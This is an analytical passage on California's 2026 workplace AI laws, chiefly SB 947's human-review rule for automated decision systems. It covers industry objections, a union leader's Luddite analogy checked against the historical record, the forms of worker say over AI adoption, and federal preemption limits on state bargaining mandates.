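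One complaint was that the bills covered harmless tools. Choi (2025), a state senator, wrote to Newsom in *Veto Request* that SB 7 regulated even low-risk systems and decisions in which people were already involved. CalChamber's coalition, which included the tech industry group TechNet, said that SB 947 as introduced treated software that informed 1% of a decision the same as software that informed 99%. That was a fair criticism, and soon after the April hearing the bill was amended to require human review when an employer relied primarily on an ADS, rather than whenever one assisted in a decision. The definition of an ADS stayed the same. CDF Labor Law (2026), a firm that advises employers, pointed out that it is not limited to products marketed as AI.

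The coalition also warned that compliance would be expensive and that any misstep could bring a lawsuit, even for a small employer. Local governments said that union contracts already let their employees appeal personnel decisions and that nobody had given them examples of public agencies misusing the technology. The Federation replied that the bill let employers keep using ADS and only required human oversight. The final law still covers small businesses and public agencies. State officials estimated that it could bring as many as 4,000 complaints a year, but that figure is probably too high because they assumed the law would cover independent contractors, whom legislators later removed.

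CalChamber, TechNet and their allies also said the bill would discourage the development of tools that could reduce bias in decisions. Their letter, as quoted by committee staff, gave no example of such a tool, and employers could still use one if they had to check its output before firing someone.

Hoffman's objection about fraud was more specific. Banks use predictive software to spot suspicious account activity, and the same software can catch a dishonest employee. The Federation was worried about algorithms that used a worker's debts or spending habits to flag that person as likely to steal. It said that Teramind, a monitoring company, offered such algorithms. A narrower ban could have let banks examine transactions while stopping employers from judging workers by their debts. Legislators instead removed the whole ban on predictive behavior analysis.

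The Civil Justice Association of California, a business group that seeks to limit lawsuits, opposed letting workers sue. Legislators had removed that right from SB 7. McNerney put it back in SB 947, but the Assembly removed it again. Hoffman told Cortese that employees could still use the Private Attorneys General Act, a state law that lets workers sue over labor violations on the state's behalf.

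The association also argued that contractors do limited jobs on agreed terms and should not have the same rules as employees. Uber and Lyft objected that Proposition 22, a ballot measure on app-based drivers, already governs appeals against deactivation, and that a 2025 law lets rideshare drivers bargain over the same issue. They also said that the bill's limit on customer ratings would make it harder to remove unsafe drivers, even when passengers had reported serious incidents. A company could presumably have acted on the incident reports themselves.

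Their argument about existing protections is reasonable for Uber drivers but not for nurses who find shifts through apps, since neither measure covers those nurses. Legislators removed all contractors from SB 947, along with the limit on customer ratings. So the law does not protect Flex drivers and app-based nurses who are contractors, though the Federation had used both groups to argue for it.

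Uber and Lyft, like Newsom, also pointed to the California Privacy Protection Agency's new rules on automated decisions, which cover contractors as well as employees. Senate staff asked the Federation and McNerney which gaps SB 947 would fill. It may fill one by making employers check a decision before acting on it, whereas the privacy rules, as Newsom described them, help workers understand how employers use their data. SB 947 overlaps more clearly with civil rights law, which already prohibited using software to discriminate illegally. Legislators exempted employers that follow SB 947's notice rules from similar rules in other state laws, but businesses subject to the privacy agency's rules must still follow those too.

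## Her argument that workers should have a say in how AI is used

The review that SB 947 requires comes after an employer has bought a system and begun to use it. Flocks wants workers involved earlier. In her 2024 testimony, she used the history of the Luddites to argue for this. She had learned that history partly from Brian Merchant, a journalist who wrote a book about them, *Blood in the Machine*, and whom the Federation had invited to speak to its members.

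### The lesson she draws from the Luddites

Flocks began with the Luddites. She said English textile employers introduced mechanized looms and knitting machines in 1811. She described the Luddites as skilled workers who did not oppose technology. They wanted employers to train apprentices on the machines, pay enough to support a family and leave workers some control over their hours. They smashed machines because employers would not listen or negotiate. Employers then made machine-breaking a capital offense, which destroyed the movement, and children went to work in dangerous factories.

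Flocks told the committee that it took "blood, sweat, and tears" to win a ban on child labor, a minimum wage and the weekend. According to the CalMatters Digital Democracy transcript, she blamed this long struggle on the lack of regulation when the machines arrived. She concluded that standards and bargaining should come with a new technology instead of generations later.

Historians broadly support her view of what the Luddites wanted. Eric Hobsbawm, in his 1952 essay *The Machine Breakers*, called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". Workers often broke machines to pressure an employer over pay, without objecting to the machines themselves.

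Some of her details are wrong. The knitting machine was more than two hundred years old in 1811, and the knitters of Nottinghamshire, where the Luddite movement began, worked on it for a living, mostly at home or in small workshops. They objected to employers who cut their rates, hired people without apprenticeships and sold cheap stockings cut from wide pieces of cloth. In Yorkshire, however, skilled cloth finishers attacked machines that did their job, and in 1812 crowds in Lancashire attacked power looms. Better pay for running these machines would not have helped the workers they replaced.

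In 1812 Parliament made breaking a knitting frame a capital crime, a law that protected employers' property. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men for crimes that included murder, robbery and an attack on a mill. Repression, a recovery in trade and cheaper food all helped to end the movement. Some Nottingham employers had agreed to higher rates, but the knitters had little means of holding them to it, because unions were illegal until 1824 and the House of Lords rejected a bill to regulate the trade.

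Living standards afterwards fit her argument fairly well. According to the economic historian Robert Allen in *Engels' Pause* (2009), output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12%. After 1840, wages grew faster than output. Other historians, including Gregory Clark, estimate larger early wage gains, but few dispute that handloom weavers' pay collapsed.

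This history is good evidence that workers can wait decades for a share of the gains from new machines, but weaker evidence that early regulation would have spared them the wait, since war and rapid population growth also held wages down. The analogy also mixes automation with algorithmic management. The Yorkshire machines took over the finishers' work, whereas a program that times a warehouse picker makes her job harder without replacing her. Flocks overstated the similarity when she said that the guardrails Bernhardt had just listed were "basically what the Luddites demanded in 1811". Both lists include training and bargaining, but Bernhardt also wanted employers to test systems for harm before using them and to tell workers about all the data-driven technology in the workplace.

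### What a say could mean in a hospital

If a hospital plans to buy software that ranks emergency patients by how urgently they need care, giving its nurses "a say" could mean any of six things.

| Form of say | What the nurses could do | What the hospital could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Learn about the tool before it goes live and prepare questions | Leave the questions unanswered |
| Consultation | Warn managers that the tool may rank quiet stroke patients too low | Listen, then buy it anyway |
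| Bargaining over effects | Negotiate training, staffing and protection from discipline for disagreeing with the tool | Decide alone whether to buy it |
| Bargaining over adoption | Negotiate whether to buy it, when, and after what trial | Go ahead after a genuine deadlock, unless the contract forbids it |
| Right to override | Move a patient up the list when the ranking looks wrong | Keep the tool in use |
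| Influence over development | Help the developer choose what the tool measures and test it on past cases | Buy a different product |

These forms of say give workers different powers, so they are hard to order from weak to strong. A nurse with a right to override the tool's ranking could save a patient's life, but she could not make the hospital drop the tool, however often she corrected it. Nurses who bargained over adoption could stop a bad purchase, but if they agreed to the tool, they could then have no power over its individual rankings.

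Flocks asked for bargaining and for more attention to what companies develop, but she did not specify whether unions should bargain over adoption itself or only over its effects. The demands she attributed to the Luddites, on training, pay and hours, are mostly about effects. Bernhardt was more explicit at the same hearing: she wanted workers to "fully participate" in decisions about which technologies companies develop, how employers use them and who gets the gains from higher productivity.

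The Federation's AI principles might show where it stands on adoption, but Flocks gave legislators copies without describing the contents in her statement. Other unions' documents are only a rough guide to those principles. The national AFL-CIO, which has its own principles, wants employers to negotiate the adoption of new technology with unions. *An Alternative Vision for the Future of Tech and Work* summarizes an analysis of 19 statements by 17 unions and worker organizations. None of the statements called for an outright ban on AI, and their demands included the right to bargain over "if, when, and how" employers deploy new technology. Since unions widely share this view, the Federation probably holds a similar one.

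### Managers' right to choose

People who would leave the choice to managers usually argue that managers answer for the result. The hospital pays for the triage software, and patients may sue the hospital if the software fails. The US Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981), about a cleaning company that ended its contract with a nursing home and dismissed its employees there. The Court noted that managers may need speed, flexibility and secrecy. It held that the company had to bargain over the effects on its employees, but not over the decision to end the contract.

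Bargaining can also delay tools that would help workers. If the hospital wanted to install ceiling lifts so that nurses no longer had to move heavy patients by hand, the union could hold up the lifts for nine months to get a raise. Nurses would go on injuring their backs in the meantime. Flocks wants companies to develop tools that make jobs less physically punishing, so this delay should matter to her. Workers could also lose their jobs if competitors modernize first.

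Some research on investment supports the employers' side. The economist Barry Hirsch reviewed studies of American unions in 2004 and concluded that unionized companies tended to invest less in equipment and research than comparable nonunion ones. *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, examined a 1994 German reform that no longer required newly incorporated companies to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards. But there, the companies that kept worker representatives invested more. Holding a minority of board seats is different from having a union that can bargain over software, so the German result shows only that some forms of worker say are compatible with high investment.

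Unions reply that workers know the job and notice faults early. Amanda Ballantyne, who directs the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, argued at a union conference in January 2025 that workers know best what a new tool means for safety, according to The Markup, a CalMatters news outlet. The janitor who testified at the 2024 hearing described days when the clock-in app did not work because a phone had failed or a coworker could not afford that month's phone bill, and the janitors had to explain themselves to a supervisor. They could easily have predicted these problems if anyone had asked them.

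Tilly, drawing on 63 hour-long interviews with store employees and managers, told the same hearing that glitches in some new retail technologies happened weekly or more often. The interviews are decent evidence that staff see the faults, but they cannot show that managers would have acted on a warning. New America's *How Labor Unions Are Navigating AI* quotes three writers on business and labor, Roy Bahat, Thomas Kochan and Liba Wenig Rubenstein, who argued that companies get the best returns on technology when they combine it with training, changes in work processes and "worker input". An employer could get that input by consulting its staff, so this argument supports consultation more than bargaining.

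Contracts are more direct evidence of what bargaining can achieve. Unions have already won limits on surveillance and protections against displacement, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, a November 2026 report by Margaret Poydock and Samantha Sanders. At Eastern Illinois University, a 2026 agreement prohibits laying off union-represented staff "as a direct result" of generative AI, according to a toolkit from the American Federation of Teachers (AFT (2026)). The university can still adopt any tools it likes, so the agreement avoids most of the delay that employers fear. But the university could still cut jobs by leaving posts empty when people retire, the kind of loss that Flocks wanted the state to count when she testified on SB 951.

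### What federal law lets California do

California cannot simply order private employers to bargain over AI. The National Labor Relations Act (NLRA), the federal law on private-sector unions, already requires them to bargain with a recognized union over pay, hours and working conditions. Courts have read the act to leave states very little room to change those rules, a limit called preemption.

The Roosevelt Institute points out that the NLRA does not clearly make algorithmic management a subject on which employers must bargain. But unions have some useful precedents. In 1997 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, ruled that Colgate-Palmolive had to bargain over hidden cameras in the workplace. A union could argue that software used to discipline workers is similar. Even if the argument succeeded, the employer would only have to negotiate in good faith and could eventually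 act without an agreement.

States have more freedom to set minimum standards that apply whether or not a workplace has a union, as they do with the minimum wage. SB 947's rules on discipline and firing are standards of this kind. *Regulating AI in the Workplace*, from Harvard Law School's Center for Labor and a Just Economy, suggests that states could also rely on their authority over privacy and civil rights.

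The NLRA does not cover public employees or independent contractors, so states can give them bargaining rights of their own. In 2025 Pennsylvania's governor agreed with SEIU Local 668, a union of state social services workers, to create a worker board to oversee the use of generative AI. California could likewise require a county hospital to bargain over triage software, but it probably could not require a private hospital to do so.

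California and New York have tried to get around the federal limit with laws that would largely reproduce the NLRA at state level if the federal board fails to act or no longer can. Federal courts have blocked both for now, with some exceptions, according to the Center for Labor and a Just Economy (2026). In the Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy*, Patrick Oakford asks Congress to lift preemption for multi-employer bargaining over AI. Poydock and Sanders want Congress to strengthen bargaining through bills such as the PRO Act, which would make it easier to form unions.

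Without such changes, bargaining will not help most workers, because only about 6% of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union. Federal law would protect nurses at a nonunion hospital from retaliation if they complained together about a triage tool, but the hospital would not have to negotiate with them.

One alternative is a standards board, where representatives of workers, employers and government set conditions for a whole industry. OnLabor's *Building Worker Power in a Precarious Federal Landscape* gives California's Fast Food Council as an example. Such a board could set rules for scheduling software in every restaurant it covers, including those without a union. It would be less useful to staff at one restaurant who wanted to object to a particular product.

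### How much say the 2026 laws give workers

None of the four workplace AI laws that the Federation sponsored and Newsom signed on September 30, 2026 gives workers a vote on adopting AI or a right to bargain over it. If software recommended firing a nurse, SB 947 would require the hospital to check the recommendation, but the hospital would choose the reviewer and could have bought the software without asking any nurse. The surveillance laws ban particular uses, and SB 951 gives workers more information about layoffs caused by AI. In the California Federation of Labor Unions' announcement of the signings, Liz Shuler, president of the national AFL-CIO, acknowledged that there was "still a long way to go" before workers had a say in how employers and developers use and build AI.

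AB 1979, sponsored by the California Nurses Association and signed the same day, comes closer to a right to override. It requires that licensed health professionals, not AI, keep making the decisions in clinical practice. An emergency nurse could presumably use it to reject the software's ranking of a patient, but not to stop the hospital from buying the software.

Newsom had also signed SB 928, which forbids replacing California State University faculty with AI, and AB 2148, which requires public school employees and contractors to be people. Unions sponsored both, but both are prohibitions that leave staff at a particular campus or school nothing to negotiate.

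As introduced in February 2026, AB 1898 would have required employers to give workers and their union 90 days' notice of new AI tools, according to the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *AB 1898* (2026). The bill would not have obliged employers to negotiate, but with that notice a union could ask to bargain before managers had organized the work around the tool.

The state's privacy rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, require an employer assessing the risks of such a system to consult the employees who operate it, but not the people it manages. A hospital using scheduling software, for example, could consult the administrator who runs the program and none of the nurses whose shifts it sets. The Roosevelt Institute suggests that unions make up for this by having thousands of members request information about how the software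 evaluates them, then using the combined answers to negotiate a contract.
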